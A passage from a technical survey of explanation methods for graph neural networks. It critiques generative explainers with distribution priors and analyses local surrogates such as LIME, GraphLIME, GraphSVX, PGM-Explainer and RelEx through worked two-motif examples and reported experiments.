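| DiGNNExplainer | 0.432 | 0.639 |

DiGNNExplainer's graphs contain the most motifs, but their average class probability is not far above the one third expected from guessing. On BA-Shapes, which has four classes, the figure for motifs is 0.766 and the class probability is 0.315, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Das and Heindorf attribute the low probabilities to the network's heavy bias towards one class, which means that it often predicts only one class in four correctly. The explanations therefore contain motifs that the network does not reliably recognise, and someone who saw only the graphs would think that it had learned the classes well.

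For House-X, GNNInterpreter used a low weight on similarity and did not generate the exact motif. That mismatch led Wang and Shen to find the decoys that fool their network. GIN-Graph generated the exact motif, which Yue and colleagues count as a success. But they did not test decoys, and if their network has the same flaw, the more realistic explanation hides it.

Defenders of the prior can reply that omitting it is worse, because the explanation may then describe the network's behaviour on graphs that will never occur. Wang and Shen argue that what matters is how the network reasons over the real distribution. The network also still influences the explanation when a prior is used. Yue and colleagues insist that the network's feedback must guide generation, because explaining a model differs from explaining a dataset, even when the two explanations look alike. And if the network gives a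 realistic graph a probability of 0.99, that probability describes the network's behaviour, wherever the graph came from.

This reply is right about the graph as a whole but not about its parts, which are what people look at in an explanation graph. If a molecule with a carbon ring and a nitro group gets a probability of 0.99, the score may be due to the ring, the nitro group or both. The more of a graph's content the prior can supply, the less readers can infer about the network from finding that content in the graph.

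### Running the same generator on another network

One can measure how much of an explanation comes from the prior by changing only the network. This involves shuffling the labels of the training graphs, training a second network on them, and running the generator on that network with the prior still fitted to the original data and labels. The second network cannot learn what distinguishes mutagens from shuffled labels. If 90 of 100 generated graphs contain a nitro group for the original network and 85 do for the second, the nitro groups come almost entirely from the prior. If only 10 do for the second, most of the nitro groups come from the original network.

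A planted shortcut tests whether the explainer can report something other than the obvious pattern. For instance, two networks can be trained on the same graphs, in which patterns A and B occur independently, one to detect A and the other to detect B. A prior fitted to these graphs without labels is the same for both networks, but the explanations should differ. If both show A, the explainer is describing the data rather than the networks. The Spurious Motifs dataset allows a similar test with a network that has learned to rely on the base of the graph and ignore the motif. The prior should then be fitted to graphs in which base and motif are uncorrelated, because otherwise it would introduce the shortcut itself.

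The papers on GNNInterpreter, GIN-Graph, DiGNNExplainer, PAGE and GCFX do not report either control. The closest is an experiment by Shin and colleagues, who trained networks on data with 0% to 50% of the labels corrupted, in steps of 5%. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the explanation's class probability tracked the network's test accuracy. This coefficient compares every pair of networks, and is 1 if the more accurate network always gives the higher probability and −1 if it always gives the lower one.

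| Dataset | PAGE | XGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.734 | −0.404 |
| Grids | 0.564 | −0.164 |
| Benzene | 0.236 | −0.309 |
| Mutagenicity (called MUTAG in the paper) | 0.443 | 0.250 |
| Solubility | 0.216 | 0.098 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.818 | 0.127 |

PAGE does better on every dataset, although 0.236 is a weak relationship. It means that, of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven networks, 34 were in the expected order and 21 were not. The experiment is also the wrong test for this purpose, because it tracks the explanation's score and not whether its content changes when the network has learned less. A house drawn by hand, without using any network, would probably do very well, because networks that have learned the task give houses a high probability and badly trained ones do not. Shin and colleagues give much the same explanation for XGNN's negative values, which is that accurate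 networks give its graphs a low probability because the motifs in them are incomplete. Explanations do well on this measure when they agree with the data, and a strong prior provides that agreement.

They also compared the trained network with an untrained one. They passed PAGE's prototypes to GNNExplainer, an instance-level method that assigns importance to the parts of a graph, and measured the share of importance that fell on the known motif. With the trained network, the share was 0.846 for houses and 0.703 for benzene, only 4.8% and 1.7% higher than with the untrained one. A high share is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned. With a simpler gradient-based method, the trained network's share was 159% higher for houses but 6% lower for benzene. Each comparison used the same prototype for both networks, so none of them shows what PAGE would have returned for an untrained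 network.

An easier check is to repeat the search with several values of $\lambda$ and note which patterns appear only when the prior is strong. This check suggests that the nitro groups in GNNInterpreter's mutagenic graphs may come from the prior, since they disappeared when Wang and Shen removed the similarity term. However, the network also responded to nitro groups attached to random graphs. That experiment used no prior, so the response must come from the network.

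## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

To find out why a network classified a particular molecule as mutagenic, a chemist can fit a local surrogate, which is a simple model of the network's outputs around that molecule. A graph generated for the whole class is of little help here. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which fits local surrogates for any classifier.

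### What LIME leaves to the user

LIME minimises the weighted squared error that defines a local surrogate, plus a penalty on complicated models. Four choices determine what it returns: the readable variables, the sampling method, the weights, and the family of simple models. Local surrogate methods for graphs differ in these choices.

Each of LIME's variables records whether one part of the input, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image, is on or off. LIME draws samples by switching off a random selection of parts. The weight of a sample is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the input and the user sets the width $\sigma$. The simple model is a weighted sum of the variables with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. LIME selects the $K$ variables with Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. It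 then refits the coefficients of the selected variables by weighted least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the chosen variables cannot express some kinds of behaviour. If a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why. Similarly, switches for single atoms cannot express how a network responds to the share of a molecule made up of nitro groups. A weighted sum can also fail because the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. A large fitting error on the samples can indicate this problem.

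To test whether LIME finds what a classifier uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any document, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME recovered over 90% of these words. They also built a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

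### Two motifs and four masks

The effect of the four choices is easy to calculate for the two-motif classifier. Take a graph that contains both motifs, and let $z_A$ be 1 if motif A is kept and 0 if it is removed, with $z_B$ defined in the same way. There are then only four possible masks. Fitting a weighted sum to the logits, with equal weight on each mask, gives

$$g = -1 + 2z_A + 2z_B$$

| Mask | Network's logit | Fitted value |
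|---|---|---|
| both motifs kept | 2 | 3 |
| only A kept | 2 | 1 |
| only B kept | 2 | 1 |
| both removed | −2 | −1 |

The fit explains two thirds of the variation in the logits ($R^2 = 0.67$). Removing motif A from this graph would not change the logit, because B is still there, but the fit's coefficient of 2 for A implies that the logit would fall by 2. The coefficient is the average of the drop from removing A when B is present, which is 0, and the drop when B is absent, which is 4.

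Now suppose the mask that removes both motifs is further from the input and gets a smaller weight $w$, while the other three keep a weight of 1. Both slopes become

$$\frac{8w}{1+3w}$$

This is 1.6 for $w = 0.5$, 0.62 for $w = 0.1$ and 0.08 for $w = 0.01$, and it goes to zero as $w$ does. The slopes shrink in a similar way with LIME's own kernel. If $D^2$ is the number of motifs removed and all four masks are drawn equally often, they are 1.75 for a width of $\sigma = 2$, 1.08 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.07 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The same network and graph therefore yield the explanation "A and B both matter" or "neither matters", depending on a setting the user may never have looked at.

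The sampling matters as much as the kernel, because a mask drawn ten times counts ten times in the fit. If the sampler removes each motif independently with 10% probability, both slopes are 0.4 even without a kernel.

A comparison with two other classifiers shows what the slopes mean. One outputs 2 if both motifs are present and −2 otherwise. The other starts at −2 and adds 2 for each motif present.

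| | Either motif is enough | Both motifs are needed | Each motif adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with both, one or no motif | 2, 2, −2 | 2, −2, −2 | 2, 0, −2 |
| Slopes with equal weights | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| $R^2$ with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Slopes as $w$ goes to zero | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

With equal weights, the coefficients are identical for three networks that work quite differently. The very local fit distinguishes them because it measures only the effect of removing one motif while keeping everything else. Both approaches are reasonable, but a coefficient can't be interpreted until "local" is defined.

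$R^2$ does not reliably identify the right definition. For the two-motif classifier it falls to 0.21 at $w = 0.1$ and 0.03 at $w = 0.01$, even though the fitted values get closer to the network's outputs on the three masks that still count. Those three outputs are all 2, so hardly any variation is left to explain.

A richer family of models would remove the ambiguity. With a product term, the fit is exact:

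$$g = -2 + 4z_A + 4z_B - 4z_Az_B$$

The coefficient of −4 on the product term shows that the motifs can replace each other. For the network that needs both motifs, this coefficient is +4 and those on the single terms are 0. But 20 variables form 190 pairs, so a model with every single and product term has 210 coefficients, too many for a simple explanation.

All these fits depend on the network's output for the graph without either motif, which training may never have constrained.

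### GraphLIME compares a node with its neighbours

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) explains the prediction for a single node, such as a paper in Cora, by listing the features that best account for the predictions in its neighbourhood. The samples are the node and all nodes within $N$ steps of it ($N$ was 2 in the experiments). For each of these nodes, GraphLIME records the feature vector $x_i$ and the network's prediction $y_i$ on the original graph, so it needs no altered graphs.

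GraphLIME then asks which features make nodes alike in the same way as their predictions do. For every pair of nodes $i$ and $j$, it measures how similar they are in feature $k$ and how similar their predictions are, using Gaussian kernels:

$$K^{(k)}_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_i^{(k)}-x_j^{(k)})^2}{2\sigma_x^2}\right),\qquad L_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

Each kernel value is 1 for identical nodes and falls towards 0 as they become more different. With $n$ nodes, this gives one $n \times n$ matrix per feature and one for the predictions. GraphLIME centres each matrix by subtracting its row and column averages, and scales it so that its squared entries add up to 1. Writing $\bar K^{(k)}$ and $\bar L$ for the results, it solves

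$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \frac12\Big\|\bar L-\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2+\rho\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k$$

The first term is the squared difference between the similarity of the predictions and a weighted sum of the feature similarities. The second is a Lasso penalty, so most of the $d$ features get a coefficient of exactly zero. The features with the largest coefficients form the explanation. The technique is called HSIC Lasso, after the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence between two variables. With Gaussian kernels, the criterion is zero only if the variables are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships.

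Multiplying out the square shows what the objective rewards:

$$\frac12\sum_{k,m}\beta_k\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,f_m)-\sum_k\beta_k\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k,y)+\frac12$$

NHSIC is the normalised criterion, $f_k$ is the column of values for feature $k$, and $y$ holds the predictions. The middle term is relevance, which favours features on which the predictions depend. The first term is redundancy, and it penalises choosing two features that depend on each other.

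Suppose word 1 has a relevance of 0.50, word 2 has a relevance of 0.45, their dependence on each other is 0.9, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The best solution gives word 1 a coefficient of 0.40 and word 2 a coefficient of zero. If the two words were independent of each other, word 2 would get 0.35. The explanation can therefore omit a feature because it already includes a similar one, even if the network uses both.

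When a feature has only two values, as the word features in Cora do, its Gaussian kernel also has only two values. After centring and scaling, the NHSIC between two words is then their squared correlation. The nonlinear kernel on the features therefore adds nothing on Cora, although the kernel on the predictions can still matter.

The objective also adds up a separate contribution from each feature. A network might predict a class when a paper contains exactly one of two words. If the words occur independently, each in half of the papers, neither word on its own is associated with the prediction, so HSIC Lasso would tend to drop both.

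### Association among neighbours

GraphLIME does not change the graph. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) makes this explicit by describing several explainers in a common form, where each builds masks, turns them into a new graph and runs the network on it. For GraphLIME, the "new" graph is the original one, and the mask only selects which neighbour's features and prediction to read. The method therefore avoids off-distribution graphs, but its coefficients measure an association among neighbours rather than the effect of an intervention.

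Suppose the network relies on the word "neuron" and ignores "synapse", but the same neighbours contain both words. The two columns are then identical, so the objective depends only on the sum of their coefficients, and fitting the model doesn't reveal which word matters. Deleting "synapse" from the paper and running the network again would show that the network ignores it.

Small neighbourhoods make such coincidences common. A paper in Cora has about four links on average and 1,433 word features, which means many words must share the same pattern across its neighbours. The neighbours' predictions may also be nearly the same, since papers tend to cite others on the same subject. Centring then reduces the prediction matrix to almost zero, and scaling magnifies the small differences that remain. If the predictions are exactly equal, the scaling divides by zero.

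The objective gives the explained node no special weight. Two nodes with the same neighbourhood and the same predicted class receive the same explanation, even if they share no words.

GraphLIME also relates each neighbour's prediction to that neighbour's own features, although message passing bases the prediction partly on the surrounding nodes. It may therefore miss a word that influences the network mainly through cited papers. GraphLIME uses the links only to determine which nodes count as neighbours. Huang and colleagues mention multiplying the kernel matrices by the adjacency matrix as a way to use the links directly, but they treat every pair of sampled nodes alike.

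The output is a list of features, which doesn't show which neighbour or link mattered. For that reason, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) leaves explanations by single features out of its comparison of twelve explainers.

The coefficients cannot be negative, so they do not show whether a word raises or lowers the probability. This matters in applications such as *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2025), which studies how climate and land use affect the number of links between plants and pollinators. The paper reviews GraphLIME but mainly uses gradient-based methods, several of which give each feature a signed score and work with continuous outputs.

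### GraphLIME's experiments

Huang and colleagues first tested whether GraphLIME ignores noise. They added ten random features to every node in Cora and in Pubmed, a larger citation network, then trained GraphSAGE and GAT networks on the data. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They then explained the predictions for 200 test nodes. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely selected any of the noise features, whereas LIME usually selected one to four, about as many as a random choice of features would include.

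This result counts against LIME, but it is only weak evidence that GraphLIME is faithful. Random features have no relationship with the classes, so a method that described the dataset and ignored the network would avoid them too. The test also assumes that the network ignored the noise, which the required test accuracy of above 80% does not guarantee.

The second experiment follows one by Ribeiro and colleagues and uses a simulated user who has to decide which predictions to trust. Huang and colleagues declared a random 30% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing these features changed it. The simulated user had to decide from only the $K$ features in the explanation. The F1 scores below are in percent, for $K = 10$. A score is high only if the user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others.

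| Dataset and network | GraphLIME | LIME | GNNExplainer | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 95.3 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 71.7 | 40.4 |
| Cora, GAT | 96.1 | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 37.1 |
| Pubmed, GraphSAGE | 92.5 | 83.6 | 79.5 | 63.5 | 21.9 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 92.1 | 79.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 36.2 |

"Greedy" removes the most influential features one by one until the prediction changes. GraphLIME has the highest score in every row, but the simulated user applied different rules to different methods. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features in the explanation changed the output of a linear approximation. For the other three, the user distrusted a prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature.

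The second rule is much stricter. If 30% of features are untrustworthy on average, an explanation with ten features contains no untrustworthy ones only about 3% of the time. Even a perfect list of the ten most important words would usually lead the user to distrust a sound prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the two rules because their greedy and random baselines do not indicate how much each feature contributes. That is a fair reason, but the gap of almost 18 points between GraphLIME and GNNExplainer on the first row therefore reflects both the quality of the explanations and the strictness of the rule.

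Applied literally, the harsh rule would also limit the random explainer's F1 score to about 5 or 6, far below the reported 40.4, so the actual test was probably more lenient than described.

GraphLIME's lead of 5 to 13 points over LIME is better evidence, because the comparison uses the same rule for both. But the score also depends on a separate linear model. HSIC Lasso measures dependence and makes no predictions, so Huang and colleagues needed that model to decide whether the answer changed. The experiment shows that GraphLIME selects useful features for such a model.

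In a third experiment, the simulated user chose the better of two networks by counting noise features in the explanations of their predictions. GraphLIME's explanations helped the user choose correctly, and helped more as the number of explained nodes grew from 5 to 30. With LIME or GNNExplainer, the user did only slightly better than guessing.

### GraphSVX and Shapley values

GraphSVX goes back to altering the graph and sets the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For the two-motif classifier, A raises the logit from −2 to 2 if it arrives first and adds nothing if it arrives second. Its Shapley value is therefore $(4+0)/2 = 2$, and so is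 B's.

To explain the prediction for a node, GraphSVX treats the node's features and the other nodes as players. It switches off a feature by setting it to its average over the dataset, and switches off a node by cutting all its links. If a distant node is kept but the nodes leading to it are not, it would lose its connection to the explained node. GraphSVX then restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it average features. It runs the network on each altered graph and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. With $M$ players in total, a mask that keeps $s$ of them has the weight

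$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{M\,s}\binom{M-1}{s}^{-1}$$

With five players, the weight is 0.2 for masks that keep one or four of them and 0.067 for masks that keep two or three. For the full and the empty mask, the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match the network exactly on both. In the two-motif case, this fixes the intercept at −2 and makes the two slopes add up to 4. The remaining two masks are symmetrical, so each slope is again 2.

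LIME gives a mask less weight the more it removes, whereas GraphSVX gives the empty mask as much weight as the full one, so its weights are not local in LIME's sense. They do ensure that the coefficients add up to the difference between the network's output for the instance and its output with everything switched off. But the coefficients are ambiguous in the same way as those of the equal-weight fit. The network that requires both motifs and the one that adds 2 for each still have the same Shapley values, 2 and 2, because Shapley values split the effect of a combination equally between its members. For the two-motif classifier, each motif's own 4 is reduced by half of the −4 for the pair, leaving 2. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by also calculating effects for groups of nodes. This is easier in a GNN because a node's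 vector depends only on nodes within as many steps as there are layers.

Duval and Malliaros prove that their regression yields Shapley values for the network's expected prediction if the network is linear and the features are independent. A GNN is not linear, so the coefficients are instead Shapley values for a different game, in which the payoff is the network's output on a graph with average features and missing links.

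The number of masks doubles with every player, so GraphSVX has to limit how many it uses. It drops nodes too far away to influence the prediction and features close to their average. It also varies features and nodes separately, first the features with all other nodes switched off, then the nodes with all features switched on. For ten features and ten nodes, this separation reduces the number of masks from about a million to about two thousand.

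The shortcut can change the answer. Suppose a word matters only if a certain neighbour is present. The word has no effect while the neighbours are switched off, so it gets zero credit and the neighbour gets all of it. Their true Shapley values would be equal. Duval and Malliaros report that the explanations were identical in their experiments, so such combinations may have been rare.

The GraphSVX paper measured how well each explainer recovered the known motifs in synthetic datasets and the Mutagenicity molecules (which it calls MUTAG). GraphSVX beat GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and PGExplainer (which trains a small network to score edges) on all but one task. The paper then repeated the noise test on Cora and Pubmed with 20% extra features, and GraphSVX selected almost none of the added features. It also selected almost no artificial noise nodes, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well.

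To check whether the GAT network ignored the noise nodes, Duval and Malliaros looked at its attention weights. These averaged 0.11 for noise nodes and 0.15 for ordinary ones, so noise nodes received about three quarters as much attention. An explanation that leaves them out entirely may therefore understate their influence on the network's predictions.

*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) still uses this kind of linear regression as a surrogate, because computing exact Shapley values would require running the network on every possible mask.

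### PGM-Explainer and conditional probabilities

In *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) object to weighted sums because the parts of a graph rarely act independently. Their surrogate is a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by arrows, with a probability table for each variable. Each table gives its variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

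PGM-Explainer first collects records. In each round it perturbs every node with a fixed probability by replacing its features with the average over all nodes, runs the GNN, and notes which nodes it perturbed and whether the prediction changed significantly. (When it explains a node, it also notes whether the predictions for the surrounding nodes changed.) It then discards variables that show no dependence on the target. From the rest, it searches for the Bayesian network with the highest value of

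$$\text{log-likelihood}-\frac{\log n}{2}\times\text{number of parameters}$$

where $n$ is the number of records. With 800 records, which was enough for most of the synthetic datasets, an additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.3 to be worth including. The search changes one arrow at a time and stops when no change improves the score.

For the two-motif classifier, suppose the explainer perturbs each motif as a whole in half of the records. The prediction changes in 25% of all records and in 50% of those in which A was perturbed. The full table is more informative:

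| Perturbed | Probability of a change if either motif is enough | Probability of a change if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The two classifiers with the same slopes and the same Shapley values now have clearly different explanations. But the table doubles in size with every variable that points to the target, so ten such variables need 1,024 rows.

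The method selects variables by testing them in pairs, so it would miss two nodes that matter only in combination. For example, if each node is perturbed half the time, it would miss a pair where perturbing either one alone changes the prediction but perturbing both does not. Vu and Thai exclude such cases from their guarantees by assuming that some Bayesian network exactly matches all the dependences in the records. Replacing features with their average also has no effect in a graph whose nodes all have the same features, so the method can't detect which nodes matter there.

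To test whether the surrogate captures combinations, Vu and Thai designed a synthetic dataset in which no single neighbour reveals a node's role. PGM-Explainer identified the motif's nodes with an accuracy of 0.953, compared with 0.741 for a Shapley-based method and 0.612 for GNNExplainer. On a simpler dataset, where combinations matter less, the accuracies were much closer, at 0.965 for PGM-Explainer, 0.947 for the Shapley-based method and 0.925 for GNNExplainer (or 0.729 when Vu and Thai ran GNNExplainer themselves).

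Vu and Thai also explained predictions of whether traders on two Bitcoin platforms were trustworthy, based on how members rated each other. On the Bitcoin-Alpha platform, PGM-Explainer had a precision of 0.873 for the top three accounts in each explanation, compared with 0.537 for the Shapley-based method and 0.375 for GNNExplainer. An account counted as wrong if it had not rated the trader or had given a negative rating. Vu and Thai chose this criterion because they did not know which accounts the GNN relied on. It measures whether an explanation is sensible, so a faithful explanation would lose precision if the GNN relied on an account that failed the criterion.

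### Structural GraphLIME

*Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (Toyokuni and Yamada, 2023) extends GraphLIME from features to nodes and edges. Unlike GraphLIME, it does this by altering the graph. The method removes nodes or edges at random, or adds noise to node features, and runs the network on about 200 altered copies. The variables record what each copy still contains, and HSIC Lasso selects those on which the prediction depends. The coefficients therefore reflect how the prediction responds to changes made to the graph.

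Since important nodes often belong together, the method offers two penalties that favour whole substructures. The group penalty sums $\lambda\|\gamma_\pi\|_2$ over chosen groups of nodes $\pi$, where $\gamma_\pi$ contains the coefficients in the group. It tends to keep or drop each group as a whole, so in a molecule one might define a group for each functional unit. The fused penalty, which needs no groups, adds $\mu|\alpha_u-\alpha_v|$ for every edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, which pushes linked nodes towards equal coefficients.

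With the four masks of the two-motif graph and no penalty, the method gives each motif a coefficient of one third. It would do the same for the network that needs both motifs, because the measure of dependence doesn't account for direction and treats each variable separately.

One of Toyokuni and Yamada's experiments is close to a real two-motif classifier. They joined two rings, and a graph was positive if at least one ring had a hub, a central node linked to all the others. When both rings have a hub, either is enough. They checked whether both hubs were among the two highest-scoring nodes:

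| Method | Both hubs in the top two | At least one hub in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Structural GraphLIME, plain Lasso | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Structural GraphLIME, group penalty | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Structural GraphLIME, fused penalty | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| SubgraphX | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| PGExplainer | 0.00 | 0.56 |

SubgraphX looks for an important connected subgraph. Toyokuni and Yamada say this is why it fails to find both hubs, which are not linked. GNNExplainer does not require a connected subgraph, but it searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and one hub is enough to do that.

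Structural GraphLIME finds the second hub only if some of its samples lack both hubs. It removed four nodes per sample. In a graph of 12 nodes, this removes both hubs in about 9% of samples, or 18 out of 200. In a graph of 32 nodes, it removes both in only 1.2% of samples, or two or three out of 200, and there is a 9% chance that no sample lacks both. Toyokuni and Yamada acknowledge that the method needs many more samples as graphs grow, up to $2^n$ for $n$ nodes if nothing is known about the structure that matters.

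The method also did well at finding a single edge that joined two rings. On MUTAG, the researchers blanked out the selected atoms and measured how much the network's score dropped. By this measure, the method did better than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer but worse than SubgraphX. The researchers add that it works poorly when the prediction does not depend on a distinct motif.

Random sampling means that two runs can give different explanations. *QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) therefore fits many surrogates to separate sets of altered graphs and reports how much their results vary. The method is for graph networks on quantum computers, whose outputs are themselves random, but random sampling affects explanations of ordinary networks too. A statistical bound implies that about 185 independent repetitions are enough to estimate the distribution of a class probability to within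 0.1 everywhere, with 95% confidence. The bound concerns only repeatability. For example, surrogates that all use the four equally weighted masks have slopes of 2 and 2, whichever of the three classifiers they are fitted to.

### RelEx, a surrogate that needs its own explainer

A surrogate can copy the network more closely if it does not have to be readable. *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) fits a second GNN, a graph convolutional network $g$, around the node whose prediction it explains. It samples connected subgraphs by starting at that node and following each edge outwards with a fixed probability, so nearby nodes appear more often than distant ones. It then runs the original model on each sample and trains $g$ to reproduce the original model's outputs.

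This gives them gradients, which the original model may not provide. They use these gradients to learn a mask $M$ over the node's neighbourhood $A$ by minimising

$$L\big(Y,\ g(A\odot M)\big)+\Psi(M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The first term is small if $g$ still predicts the original class $Y$ from the masked graph, and $\Psi$ penalises large masks. One version of RelEx uses soft masks, and another uses a relative of GNNInterpreter's Concrete distribution to obtain masks that keep or remove whole edges.

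The mask explains $g$, so it explains the original model only to the extent that $g$ approximates it well. The size penalty favours very small subgraphs, which may be rare among the samples used to train $g$. Soft masks differ even more from those samples because they give edges fractional weights, while the samples contained only whole edges.

Zhang and colleagues first explained a GNN that separated tree nodes from the nodes of attached grids. They scored each explainer by how well it ranked the correct edges above the others; guessing would score 0.5. RelEx with whole edges scored 0.587, GNNExplainer 0.567 and RelEx with soft masks 0.547. RelEx matched GNNExplainer without using the network's gradients, but none of the scores is much better than chance. RelEx did better on a statistical model built from logical rules, to which GNNExplainer does not apply. RelEx with soft masks scored 0.708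 on that model, and an adapted version of Anchors, another explainer that needs only outputs, scored 0.522.

A small mask that preserves the prediction will keep one motif of the two-motif classifier and drop the other. RelEx can learn further masks, rewarding each for differing from the earlier ones, which might reveal the second motif. For an atom in MUTAG that belonged to two rings, the first mask showed one ring and the second showed both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users can pick the explanation that appeals most from their field's perspective. This is risky if the aim is faithfulness, because users would tend to pick one that agrees with what they already believe.

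Chen and colleagues' later method, *Robust Surrogate Modeling*, also explains a substitute GNN. They compare the substitute's accuracy with the original's on unweighted test graphs, and they compare the highest-scoring edges in the explanations of both networks. They report similar accuracy and substantial overlap between the edges. But they built the substitute to replace explanations of the original network, so agreement with those explanations is not clearly a good sign.

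## How perturbed graphs distort a surrogate and its evaluation

The four-mask fit gave motifs A and B a slope of 2 each, but only because the fragment left after cutting out both had a logit of $u = -2$, a value that training may never have constrained. For any $u$, averaging a motif's effect with and without the other gives

$$\text{slope} = \frac{(2-2)+(2-u)}{2} = 1-\frac{u}{2}$$

| Fragment's logit $u$ | Fragment's probability | Slope for A and for B | What the slopes suggest |
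|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2 | both motifs raise the score |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | neither motif matters |
| 6 | 0.998 | −2 | both motifs lower the score |

Three networks with these values of $u$ could agree on every real graph. The fragment accounts for the whole slope, because the other three masks all give a logit of 2.

The distortion can't be detected from $R^2$, which is 0.67 for every value of $u$ except 2, where the outputs are all equal and the fit is exact. Giving the empty mask a smaller weight $w$ changes the slopes to $2w(2-u)/(1+3w)$. For $w = 0.1$ they are 0.62, 0 and −0.62, which are smaller but still have the wrong sign when $u$ is 6. GraphSVX has the same problem, since each motif's Shapley value is also $1-u/2$. When $u$ is 2, PGM-Explainer's perturbations never change the prediction, so it has nothing to explain.

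The problem can be worse for a real molecule than in this example, because removing only one motif also damages the molecule. Three of the four outputs may therefore be unconstrained.

### What deletion and soft weights do to a graph

Deleting one edge can split a graph in two, whereas blacking out a pixel leaves an image's grid intact. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2020) gives an example with a network that detects cliques, which are groups of nodes all joined to each other. Deleting edges one at a time singled out an edge outside any clique. Removing that edge disconnected the graph, which probably made the network's output unreliable because it had been trained only on connected graphs.

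In molecules, deletion also breaks chemical rules. For instance, removing the nitrogen from a nitro group leaves two oxygen atoms attached to nothing. Keeping only the explanation changes the graph just as drastically. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out that a nitro group by itself has only two edges, while the average molecule in Mutagenicity has about 31.

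Deleting an edge can also change the messages along the remaining edges, because a GCN scales each message according to the degrees of the two nodes that the edge joins. Suppose a node has three neighbours that are connected to nothing else. With self-loops counted, each neighbour's message has a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 2} = 0.35$. Deleting two of the edges raises the third's coefficient to $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2} = 0.5$, which makes that message 41% stronger.

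Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish this structural deletion from message suppression, which sets the message to zero but leaves all the coefficients unchanged. They prove that the two are equivalent if the network sums its messages with fixed coefficients, as the graph isomorphism network (GIN) does. The two operations generally differ in a GCN, networks with attention and networks that average their messages. The fragment's logit $u$ can therefore have two values for the same network, depending on how the explainer removes the edges.

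In a GCN, the fractional weights of a soft mask change how much a node's own vector contributes to its update relative to its neighbours' vectors. If every node has four neighbours, a node's own vector makes up 20% of the weighted sum that updates it. With edge weights of 0.3 and unchanged self-loops, that share rises to $1/(1+4\cdot 0.3) = 45\%$. The network then processes nodes that are much less influenced by their neighbours than any in its training data.

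This affects even networks that learn to mask their own input. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study networks that first weight the edges by importance and then classify the weighted graph. When they ran such a network on its own weighted graph, some edges received quite different weights. They attribute this to changes in each edge's surroundings. The weights changed mostly for edges outside the known motif. Lowering the scores of unstable edges improved agreement with the known motifs in all 16 combinations of network and dataset in their main experiment.

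### Comparing only with real graphs

Faber and colleagues conclude that an explainer should use only graphs that follow the distribution of the training data, a requirement they call distribution-compliant explanation. They argue that an explainer that ignores this requirement is hard to distinguish from an adversarial attack, which also searches for small changes with large effects on the output.

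Their own method, CoGE, compares a graph with the ten most similar real graphs of the same class and the ten most similar of the other class. It measures the distance between two graphs by optimal transport. Each node carries some weight, and the distance is the lowest total cost of moving the weight from one graph's nodes to the other's, where moving weight between nodes with similar embeddings is cheap. CoGE then adjusts the weights $w$ on the nodes of the explained graph $G$ to minimise

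$$d_w(G,\text{other class}) - d_w(G,\text{same class}) + d_w(G,G)$$

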